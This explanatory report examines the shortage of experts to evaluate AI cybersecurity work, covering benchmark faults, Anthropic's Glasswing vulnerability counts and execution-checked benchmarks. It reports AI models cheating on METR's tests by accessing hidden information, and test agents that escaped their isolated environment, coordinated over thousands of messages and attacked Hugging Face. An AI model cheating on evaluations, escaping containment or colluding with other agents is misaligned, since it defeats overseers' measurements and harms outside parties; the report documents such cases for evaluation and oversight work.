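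Having three people attempt each of the 26 tasks without measured times would take 624 hours, even if each attempt took only eight hours. The real figure would be higher, because many of the tasks are longer and some people give up or fail.

Few people in security are qualified to set the human baseline. AISI reports that the best models now occasionally complete expert tasks that call for ten years' experience. To time people on such a task, an evaluator has to find specialists with that much experience who have not seen the task. The evaluator wants the same specialists as judges, but anyone who has attempted a task has a personal stake in how hard it was.

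### Tasks that no expert has checked

Test tasks can be wrong too. The answer key may be mistaken, the vulnerable program may fail to start, or there may be a way to pass without doing the work. To find such faults, a specialist has to attempt each task and compare the result with the key. Assuming four hours per task, one specialist would need 400 hours to audit a set of 100. Experts rarely audit security test sets and publish an error rate, so readers usually can't tell how many of the tasks behind a score are faulty.

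Faulty tasks mislead evaluators most when scores are very low or very high. Suppose that 8 tasks in a set of 100 are impossible because of setup mistakes. A model that solves 46 loses a few points, which matters little. A model that solves 92 has solved every solvable task, but an evaluator who doesn't know this will blame the model for the other 8 and may write about its remaining weaknesses.

A set of tasks that no model can solve may be sound but very hard, or it may contain errors that make the tasks impossible. When Irregular announced a suite of long, realistic attack scenarios, it said that recent models had mostly mastered its older tasks and that no model it had tested had solved any of the new ones. Irregular employs specialists who can rule out such errors, and presumably they have, but outsiders cannot check because the suite is private.

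### Transcripts that nobody has time to read

People also have to read the transcripts to catch models that took shortcuts. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that repeatedly cheated on METR's harder tests by accessing hidden information.

How evaluators score cheating can change a result more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. With a range that wide, the estimate is a poor measure of what the model can do without cheating.

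A specialist can determine which attempts involved cheating. This takes judgement, because a clever route that the task's author didn't foresee can look very much like a forbidden one. More specialist readers would give METR a better list of cheating attempts, but METR would still have to choose whether to count them as failures, count them as successes or leave them out.

The most extreme case so far was a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, then investigated how the agents had behaved. Their work was close to the reconstruction that forensic analysts do after a break-in, except that the agents had written down much of their reasoning. According to METR's August report, about 1,200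 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers at first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and later visits brought the total to six. At eight hours a day, they had 144 hours between them, enough to spend about seven seconds on each message or file if they did nothing else. One person spending a minute on each would need 29 weeks.

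They therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledge in their report have much worse judgement and reliability than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, hard to understand, or missing important details. The researchers could check the passages the agents flagged, but they were much less likely to notice an important message the agents had missed. At that volume, probably no human read most of the material.

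This doesn't make the findings wrong, because a message in which one agent proposes an attack to another is good evidence however the researchers found it. But unread messages, like a missing hour of logs, weaken a claim that something did not happen, such as that no agent tried to warn a person.

### Audit rules call on the same people

Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply in 2026. In July, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. In September, California's governor signed two laws, one that sets standards for organisations that employ evaluators and another that creates a registry of evaluators. Standards and a registry don't train new evaluators, though the registry might show how many qualified people there are. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six companies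 also signed a White House document that month, voluntarily pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

A bill in Massachusetts would go further, requiring a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*). Irwin thinks too few people have the right skills for a regime that strong.

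Some companies have also agreed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with some of the access that employees have. In October, Anthropic took in six people from METR, which had a staff of 35 in August, so about one in six METR staff now works on a single company. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. One of the three, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months.

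Apollo's team provides a rough basis for estimating how many evaluators a law like the Massachusetts bill might require. If five companies each needed three evaluations a year, and each evaluation took six people four months, the work would occupy 30 people full time, nearly as many as METR employs. The real number could be higher, since Apollo is examining only whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

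Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. In his experience auditing large computer systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but readers also take the report as assurance about the areas they didn't reach.

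Only some members of an audit team need to be expert judges of security work. Guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues, as summarised by Jefferson Public Radio, list privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety alongside cybersecurity among the skills that audits need. Much of METR's and Apollo's work also concerns how models behave, which a good machine-learning researcher can judge without ever having examined a hacked server. Evaluators most need security experts when assessing whether a model can break into systems, or what it did when it broke into one.

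### Would money, training or access solve it?

Perhaps the experts exist but nobody is paying them enough. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thinks the problem is partly money. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), he asks who will pay evaluators for their work.

For police forensics, this view is largely right. The Forensic Capability Network reports that practitioners call economic pressure their biggest problem. Skilled staff leave for other sectors, partly over pay and the lack of a career path, so the experts exist, and better conditions would probably bring some of them back. ISC2's respondents were more evenly divided about why their own teams lacked skills, with 30% saying they couldn't find the people and 29% saying they didn't have the budget to hire enough of them.

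METR, by contrast, is short of people rather than money. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it can raise the funds it needs but is limited by the supply of people. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that reports the interview, adds that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000. If those salaries don't fill the posts, a slightly larger grant won't either. But METR is mainly looking for full-time AI researchers, so its difficulties don't show that an evaluator would struggle to hire experienced penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission, for a few weeks of marking.

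US postings for penetration testers fell by nearly half between 2025 and 2026, according to Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026). Companies would presumably be advertising more if they were desperate for these skills, so some good testers may be free. An evaluator with a budget should try to hire them before concluding that nobody is available. Postings show what employers ask for, but not how many of the people looking for work could judge a difficult exploit.

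Training is slower, because a beginner who starts this year will not have ten years' experience until 2036. Employers may also be training fewer beginners. CyberSN classes only 9.5% of this year's postings as entry-level, and a quarter of ISC2's respondents said they lacked the time or resources to train their staff. Over the next few years, higher pay will mostly move specialists from one job to another. That is useful if they leave dull work for important work, but a hospital could also lose its only incident responder to an AI audit.

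More experts would also achieve little without access, because they couldn't examine records that a company withholds. According to Mother Jones, Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information for security reasons or to protect trade secrets, and to choose which employees the assessors may interview. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In the Hugging Face investigation, the shortage of experts was hard to separate from the limits on access, because either six months or sixty researchers would have allowed far more reading than three researchers could do in six days.

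## What happened when a model produced findings faster than experts could check them?

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. The company has published counts of the results since May, so outsiders can see where findings pile up while they wait for a person to handle them.

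### From candidate to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use the model to search for vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model to find a vulnerability. They run many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model ranks as most likely to contain bugs. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a weakness, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report with a proof of concept if the test confirms the guess. Another copy then judges whether the report is real and interesting. The candidate counts in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) include every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability.

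Candidates then wait for review by one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update from May, explains that the reviewers also look for an existing fix. The maintainer decides whether to accept the report, writes a patch and may publish an advisory. Many advisories carry a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity bug, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

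Anthropic sends some reports directly to maintainers, without a check by the outside firms. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that contractors were checking every report by hand, and promised that Anthropic would announce any change to this process in advance. By 22 May, the company had sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports, which it said the maintainers had requested. According to the November dashboard, direct disclosure "also happens" on request, which suggests that maintainers had not requested all of the later unchecked reports.

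### May and November compared

The May figures below come from Anthropic's update, dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's mailing list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
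| Findings that outside firms had reviewed | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported findings that no outside firm had checked | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported findings that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic attributed the May candidates to Mythos Preview, but the November total includes findings from other Claude models, so the increase doesn't measure the speed of one model. Over the 164 days between the two counts, the total rose by about 91 candidates a day, and outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. The number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed rose from 21,119 to 31,590. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review them all, even if the models found nothing more.

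The rates behind these averages changed sharply in late August. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,008 reviewed findings for 26 August. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-intelligence company VulnCheck, cited 26,153 candidates from what appears to be the same update (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Until then, candidates and reviews had each grown by about 32 a day, so the queue of unreviewed candidates had stayed at roughly 21,000. Over the next 68 days, the total grew by about 174 candidates a day, while the firms reviewed only about 20 a day. Part of the jump may come from counting more models, and the totals don't show why the reviews slowed.

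By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or bugs that somebody had already reported, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and the firms have confirmed many bugs that they lack the capacity to report.

In October, Anthropic wrote that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings" (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Its new service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's reports to enrolled projects without human review. Anthropic recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws (*OSS Scanner*, 2026). Those projects get their reports sooner, but their maintainers have to do the checking that the firms would have done.

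### What the 94.2% leaves open

On the dashboard, about 94% of the 6,376 reviewed candidates were confirmed, but that rate may not apply to the rest of the 37,966. Anthropic sends the findings that look most severe for review first, so the reviewed candidates are not a random sample.

The firms have reviewed only about one candidate in six and rejected 367 of those, so the counts alone leave the overall share of real findings very uncertain. If every unreviewed candidate is false, 6,009 candidates are real, or 15.8% of the total. If every unreviewed candidate is real, the number rises to 37,599, or 99.0%. Neither extreme is likely. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the overall share would be about 57%.

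Selecting findings for review by severity could push the rate up or down. A severe flaw may come with a more convincing proof of concept, which would make the reviewed findings more reliable than the rest. But the model rates severity itself, and if it exaggerates when it is wrong, its worst mistakes will be reviewed first.

The kind of bug also affects how easily a reviewer can confirm it. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can detect them while the program runs. All 112 Firefox bug reports they sent Mozilla from an earlier model proved real. A missing permission check may not crash anything, so a reviewer has more to work out, and more of those candidates could be false. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen candidates would narrow the range considerably, as a later section explains.

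A separate count from May, often quoted beside the 1,900 reviews, covers only the 6,202 findings that the model itself rated high or critical in severity. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of these. They found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and predicted nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed findings resemble the assessed ones, which may be true, but these reviews could not establish it.

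The true-positive rate also doesn't measure whether a finding is new or important to the maintainer. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if a firm confirms the bug, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firm decides whether the bug is real before the maintainer sees the report.

The number of reviewed findings that the firms had not confirmed also fell, from 432 on 26 August (4,576 of 5,008 were confirmed) to 367 by November. Reviewing more findings cannot lower this number, so Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count. Anthropic's published notes on changes between updates don't explain the drop.

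### How severe were the findings?

Anthropic has reported that its model and human reviewers closely agreed on severity, while critics have reported that most of the model's highest severity ratings did not hold up. Each claim is accurate for the findings that were compared.

| Findings compared | Who judged the model's rating | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 early reports, April | Anthropic's contractors | Same rating in 89%, within one level in 98% | Carlini and colleagues |
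| 27 findings with CVE numbers | Maintainers and independent scorers | 1 of 8 Critical ratings held | Help Net Security |
| Published findings with both ratings, September | Maintainers | Model rated 91.5% high or critical, maintainers 51.3% | Garrity |
| 1,868 findings, November | Outside firms | Same rating in 88.0%, but 170 of 302 Critical ratings held | Anthropic |

The choice of measure accounts for some of the difference. Echo, a software company that sells supply-chain security, compiled the comparison of 27 findings. The model and the later judges gave the same rating to 13 of the 27, which looks better than "one in eight." The number rated high or critical fell from 23 to 17, which is also a much smaller correction. The model overstated the severity in 13 of the 14 mismatches.

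Two of the downgrades show what the model had missed. Companies use a program called Temporal Server to coordinate long-running tasks, and it keeps different users' tasks in separate areas called namespaces. Mythos rated a flaw in it Critical because an attacker in one namespace could control tasks in another. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or Low, because the attacker would need a namespace that already held a privileged internal credential, and even then could affect only tasks they already knew about.

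Mythos rated another flaw Critical, this one in the storage program MinIO. An outside firm rated it High, and MinIO's maintainers settled on Medium, because an attacker would already need a top-level administrator's token and would gain only the ability to read data. In both cases the code was faulty, but an attacker would need so much access beforehand that the flaw would give them little more.

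In Anthropic's comparison from November, Cohen's kappa is about 0.78, but the firms may not have rated the findings independently. Anthropic's May update describes them as re-assessing severity, which suggests that they could see the model's rating, and a reviewer who sees "high" may keep that rating unless there is a reason to change it.

Selection probably matters more. The November comparison covers only reviewed findings in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. The firms agreed that 96% of those the model rated high or critical belonged in one of these two bands. The equivalent figure for the May set was 69%, counting only findings that proved real. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings when it decides what to report, so a finding that a firm downgraded to medium is less likely to be in the ledger. This would exclude many of the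 disagreements from the November comparison.

Garrity's comparison also relies on a selective sample, because maintainers' ratings usually become available through published advisories, and few findings had reached that stage by September. Garrity suspects that the model applied a generic standard of severity, and complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the CVSS answers behind each rating, which would show where the model and the maintainers disagreed. Anthropic replies that maintainers often have project-specific rules that the model doesn't have access to, so one project may rate a flaw critical while another rates it low.

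Maintainers know best how people use their software, and for Temporal and MinIO their reasons are persuasive. But accepting a high rating means extra work for them, so they are not neutral. Specialists also disagree about severity, as the CVSS experiments found, and none of these comparisons has a ground truth. Still, the comparisons together show that a security team should not sort its queue by the model's Critical label alone.

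### Forty-five reports for curl

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. He has published detailed accounts of AI-written reports, including good ones. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) recalls that Mythos's first scan of curl found only one low-severity problem. According to Garrity's summary, that scan produced five findings, of which three were false and one was an ordinary bug.

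In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, and on 5 November Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The model had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all low severity (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

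The maintainers found a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports (91%) but a vulnerability in only five (11%), so the success rate depends on which is counted. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality, but that they were too long and classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when he published.

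These results don't refute the 94.2%, because the firms had not reviewed the reports and almost all the reports carried the lowest rating. Curl's maintainers have also spent decades removing bugs, and they had recently raised their standard for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability. A less carefully maintained program might have yielded more serious flaws.

Severe findings from OSS Scanner have done better when checked. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports a check of 97 findings that the scanner rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met the testers' criteria, 11 were duplicates and one was invalid.

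In September the scanner also led an Anthropic researcher to one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. When curl uploaded a file, a malicious server could in principle run its own code on the user's machine. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity high, and brought their next release forward by two weeks. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg praises the report and its reproducible demonstration. A maintainer who stopped reading the scanner's reports after 40 trivial ones could have missed this one.

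### Disputes over the public record

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic's reason is that attackers could use a flaw before people have installed a fix.

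Anthropic's partial answer is the ledger, where it publishes a hash of each finding before it can publish the finding itself. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the finding wasn't changed in the meantime, but a match doesn't show that the finding was correct. Until Anthropic has sent the report to the maintainer, outsiders see only the hash and its date. The ledger then adds the finding's status, severity ratings and discovery date. Anthropic doesn't name the project or the type of bug until the end of the disclosure period, which gives the maintainer time to fix the flaw.

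In its May update, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many maintainers were still within the 90 days that its policy allowed, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and others had too much to do. The patched share of reported findings doubled from about 6% in May to 12% in November. The 90-day period now explains less of the shortfall, because some high- and critical-severity reports have passed it without Anthropic making them public.

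Garrity mainly complains that the published figures don't match. In June VulnCheck found 27 fixed vulnerabilities in the ledger, while Anthropic claimed 88 advisories. In September Garrity found 202 fixed, while the dashboard showed 421. By November the ledger had 217 and the dashboard 629. Delay could explain some of the gap, because Anthropic reveals a finding's details only after its disclosure period ends. Anthropic had not answered Infosecurity Magazine's questions by the time the magazine published *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

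Garrity also doubts the true-positive rate, because the September ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This argument is weaker, because Anthropic's definition of a true positive includes real bugs that others have already reported, and a slow fix doesn't show that a report was false. A better criticism is that readers may take "true positive" to mean a new vulnerability that somebody needs to fix.

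In November Anthropic corrected its count. Many of the findings it had reported were duplicates of others it had reported, so it marked them in the ledger and stopped counting them. It also dropped some findings that it had withdrawn. Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, which together make up 28% of the ledger's 7,349 entries. In October Anthropic had put the number of reports it sent without outside review at nearly 5,000, and the figure on the November dashboard is 3,225.

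The three totals that Anthropic lists as having fallen do not include the number of reports sent after outside review. Most of the duplicates were therefore probably in the unreviewed batches, which means the 94.2% may have changed little after the correction. It also means maintainers received reports of the same bug more than once and had to spend time working that out, because nobody had compared the reports first.

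Maintainers will soon have less time for each report. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the 90-day disclosure deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with reports sent in January 2027. As models improve, Anthropic sees different people finding the same bugs more often, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months. It promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many findings. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

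### New rules for people who send reports

Individuals send maintainers most AI-written reports, and no outside firm checks them first. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, said the kernel's security mailing list was "almost entirely unmanageable" because people were using the same tools to find the same bugs. He asked anyone who finds a bug with AI to also read the documentation and write a patch (Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*).

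GitHub, which hosts software projects, went further with reports about its own products. It now requires people to validate AI-assisted findings before sending them and to include a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security. GitHub closes reports about issues it has already listed as ineligible, which can damage the sender's reputation on HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. These requirements move part of the checking to the sender, but they don't help an experienced researcher whose good report is stuck behind hundreds of bad ones. One researcher, Shubham Shah, says slow responses have put him off reporting to some programmes.

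Curl has changed its rules several times. It used to pay for confirmed vulnerabilities, and in earlier years more than 15% of submissions qualified. Stenberg describes an explosion of worthless AI reports in 2025 and a decline in reports that looked respectable. The project stopped paying in early 2026, and by April he no longer considered worthless reports a problem. Curl was receiving more reports than before, and its maintainers were confirming a higher share of them than in 2024.

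The better reports still took time to judge, and there were too many of them. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public on GitHub, where anyone can help assess them or check the fix. It keeps only high- and critical-severity reports private. Stenberg admits that attackers will also see the public reports and have slightly longer to exploit the flaws before users get a fix. He considers this unfortunate but unavoidable, because the maintainers can't keep up with the reports in private.

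## When can a program replace the expert?

Curl's maintainers had a demonstration they could run, and they confirmed the upload flaw within hours. In an execution check, a program instead of a person runs the answer and observes the result, so it can mark thousands of answers overnight. Whether this replaces an expert depends on what passing the check proves.

### What a pass proves

Capture-the-flag tasks have the simplest check. Cybench, as Yan describes it, has 40 of them from four competitions, and a program compares the string that a model submits with the real flag. The first human team to solve each task took between two minutes and 25 hours. A flag is too hard to guess by luck, so a correct one shows that the model obtained something it wasn't supposed to read. It doesn't show which weakness the model used, or whether it copied a published solution. In Cybench's original tests in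 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks, but *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models now perform strongly on many of the older security benchmarks.

Developers catch memory errors by building a detector called a sanitizer into the program. It checks each memory access and stops the program at the first illegal one. Its report proves that the input made the program misuse its memory, but an attacker may only be able to use that mistake to cause a crash. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a set of 100 tasks, scores crashing and exploiting separately. The best agent triggered the target flaw in 88 tasks and exploited it in 20. A better attacker might exploit some of the other 68 flaws.

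A program can also be faulty when the detector reports nothing. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. Flaws in V8's compiler rarely caused a crash, because they made the compiler produce incorrect code instead. Other flaws appear only on repeated runs. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition run by the US military's research agency, in which one flaw crashed the program only on its second run. The organisers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some competitors' systems ran them only once and so discarded correct answers.

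A crash alone doesn't identify the flaw that caused it. *CyberGym* (2025), which has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, therefore runs each input on two versions of the program. The input must crash the original version but not the repaired one. A pass proves that some change between the two versions stopped the crash. If the developers repaired several flaws in that time, the input may have triggered any of them.

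Attacks on web applications often don't crash anything, so the grading program looks for a change in the target's state instead. Yan explains that CVE-Bench, which has 40 tasks built on critical flaws, checks for any of eight outcomes, such as a new file in a particular place, an altered database or an unauthorised administrator login. A pass proves that the attack worked on the test copy, but the same attack might fail on a company's own installation, which may be set up differently.

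ExploitBench divides an exploit into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program, and has a separate check for each. To test a model's claim that its exploit can read memory it shouldn't, the check puts a random number in that memory and passes the exploit only if it returns the number. The test runs three times with different numbers, and the exploit must succeed every time. This makes a false pass unlikely, but it also fails a real exploit that works in only two of the three runs.

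Graders usually check that the repaired program builds, that the input that used to crash it no longer does, and that the project's existing tests still pass. Passing these checks shows that the patch stops one known attack without breaking anything the tests cover. A different input may still trigger the flaw, and the patch may have broken something that has no test.

### How much a stricter check removes

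Several studies marked the same model's work with a looser check and a stricter one, which shows how many passes depend on the choice.

| Benchmark and model | Looser check | Stricter check | Passes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym (898 tasks), GPT-5.5 | Captured the flag | Used the intended flaw | 210 → 120 | Wang and colleagues |
| ExploitGym, Mythos Preview | Captured the flag | Used the intended flaw | 226 → 157 | Wang and colleagues |
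| ExploitGym, Mythos Preview | Used the intended flaw, defences off | The same, defences on | 157 → 45 | Wang and colleagues |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws), Mythos Preview | Triggered the flaw | Ran the attacker's code | 37 → 18 | Lee and Brumley |

These scores date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The gaps between the checks matter more here than the totals.

GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags without using the flaw it had been given. Wang and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that models had usually come across a nearby flaw that was easier to exploit. Occasionally a model decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the rest of the program for another. These runs should count as successes if the goal is to measure how dangerous the model is, but not if the goal is to measure how serious a particular flaw is. An execution check can't determine which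 goal applies, so a person has to decide when designing the benchmark.

ExploitGym's two auditing models agreed on 94% of 313 runs, and human reviewers settled the 19 disagreements. How much agreement to expect by chance depends on how many runs each model approved. The final count was 197 approved runs, or 63%. If each model approved about that share, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.87.

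Wang and colleagues also compared the auditors with expert labels on 58 runs. GPT-5.5 matched the experts every time. Opus 4.6 matched them on 56 and wrongly approved the other two, which had each used an unrelated flaw. Only Opus 4.6 audited the runs by Mythos Preview, so the figure of 157 may be slightly too high.

The drop from 157 to 45 concerns whether an exploit would matter in practice. Ordinary computers have defences that make exploits harder, such as placing data at unpredictable locations in memory. ExploitGym's main scores come from programs with these defences switched off. This is a reasonable way to measure skill, but most of the successful exploits would have failed against a normally protected machine.

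Low scores on ExploitGym are also hard to interpret. Not every task has a known working exploit, because writing them all would take too much expert work, and some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Together, the models solved 239 of the 898 tasks, including in runs with extra time, and nobody knows how many of the other 659 can be solved.

### When the task itself is wrong

Few people audit every task in a security benchmark, but Ding and Wu (2026) did so for CyberGym in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. They used the crash report that comes with each task to identify the flaw that caused the crash, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the software all concerned that flaw. In 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%), at least one of these didn't match.

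In 110 tasks, the description and the patch were about a different flaw from the one in the crash report. In another 205, the supposedly repaired version still contained a flaw that fitted the description, so a model could do what the task required and still be marked as failing. This seems to have happened with rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images. Two branches of its code lacked the same check, and the developers had added it to only one. An input from the model GLM-5.3 crashed the old version in the right place, but it also crashed the new version, apparently through the other branch, so CyberGym recorded a failure.

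Wrong passes were more common. GLM-5.3 passed 1,286 tasks, a score of 85.3%. Ding and Wu checked which flaw each input had triggered and found that 89 of the passes came from a different flaw than the intended one. For 10 more, there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Counting only confirmed matches lowers the score to 78.8%. One task concerned a flaw in how HarfBuzz, a program for laying out text, reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3 found a real bug in the code for another kind of table. The developers had also fixed that bug between the two versions.

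Repairing the tasks would not remove all of these errors. In tasks where the audit found nothing wrong, 39 of 1,052 passes (3.7%) still involved another flaw. In tasks that described the wrong flaw, 28 of 70 passes (40%) did. A model that follows a wrong description can hardly avoid this, so it is a bit harsh to call those 28 passes mistakes.

Ding and Wu's audit also relied on a model, DeepSeek's Flash, which assessed every task twice. Experts decided the 107 tasks on which its two assessments differed. Reviewers then rechecked 90 of the other 1,400 and changed two labels. The verdicts on which flaw an input had triggered are weaker evidence, because they came from matching crash reports or from the same model, and no independent expert has checked them. The 78.8% is therefore an estimate, but a benchmark with this many doubtful tasks can't reliably separate a model that scores 85% from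 one that scores 88%.

### Patches that pass every test

Execution checks have done worst on patches. The AI Cyber Challenge provides the best recent evidence because experts reviewed patches that had already passed automatic tests. In its August 2025 final, systems built by seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on 48 scored projects. These projects contained 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had planted.

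A system earned up to two points for an input that demonstrated a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also gain or lose seven points depending on whether it linked related findings correctly. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's report, teams also lost points for incorrect patches and for sending several patches for the same cause. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. Some of the other systems broke down partway through, so the scores don't measure skill alone.

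The organisers reviewed the submitted patches by hand after the final (*PatchIsland* (2026)). The two teams with the highest overall scores had 16% and 21% of their patches rejected as incorrect. Two other teams had more than two thirds of theirs rejected, mostly in bursts of invalid submissions on one or two projects. Another team, which tried many random inputs on each patched program for five minutes before submitting, had none rejected, though it may also have attempted easier flaws.

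Zhang and colleagues then tested simpler tools on the same 63 flaws in a separate experiment. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 of them. Two experts reviewed those patches and rejected 20 (38%). They also rejected 26 of 57 (46%) from MultiRetrieval, a small patching agent. Both tools used models from 2025. Current models may do better, but passing the automatic tests would not prove that they do.

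Many of the rejected patches had stopped the crash without removing its cause. For flaws that made a program loop forever, a common mistake was to cap the number of repetitions without fixing the loop. One patch stopped a crash by removing an instruction that released memory, so the program slowly used up memory instead. Another, for the image library libavif, produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, where no test checked the colours.

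This problem is older than language models. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) reports a manual review of 84 patches from three earlier repair tools. All 84 had passed the available tests, but only 11 were correct and 61 were incorrect.

People also write bad patches. An earlier study, cited in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025), found that about 12% of security patches were defective; 7% did not fully fix the flaw and 5% introduced a new one. Ding and Wu's audit found that the developers' own repair was incomplete in 178 CyberGym tasks, also about 12%. The best systems in the competition may therefore not be much worse than human developers, although the researchers judged different patches by different standards.

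Better automatic tests can narrow the gap. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes trying many variations of the original crashing input, which can catch a patch that blocks only one route to the flaw. But a finite number of variations can still miss a route, and more inputs won't reveal a wrong colour unless somebody has defined the right one.

Expert review catches more, but it is expensive. Reviewing the 53 Claude Code patches took one person-week, or about 45 minutes per patch. At $150 an hour, the review would cost about $6,000, roughly fifty times the $119.53 spent on model use to produce the patches. A new set of patches would need a new review.

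### Where the expert hours go

Experts do most of their work on a benchmark before any model attempts a task. Yan reports that each CVE-Bench task took between 5 and 24 person-hours to build. In the earlier hypothetical study, marking by hand would take 22.5 hours per task. Building an automatically marked task therefore takes about as long as marking one task by hand for that study, or much less. The next study can reuse the task with almost no extra work, and much of the building would have been necessary anyway to give the models something to attack.

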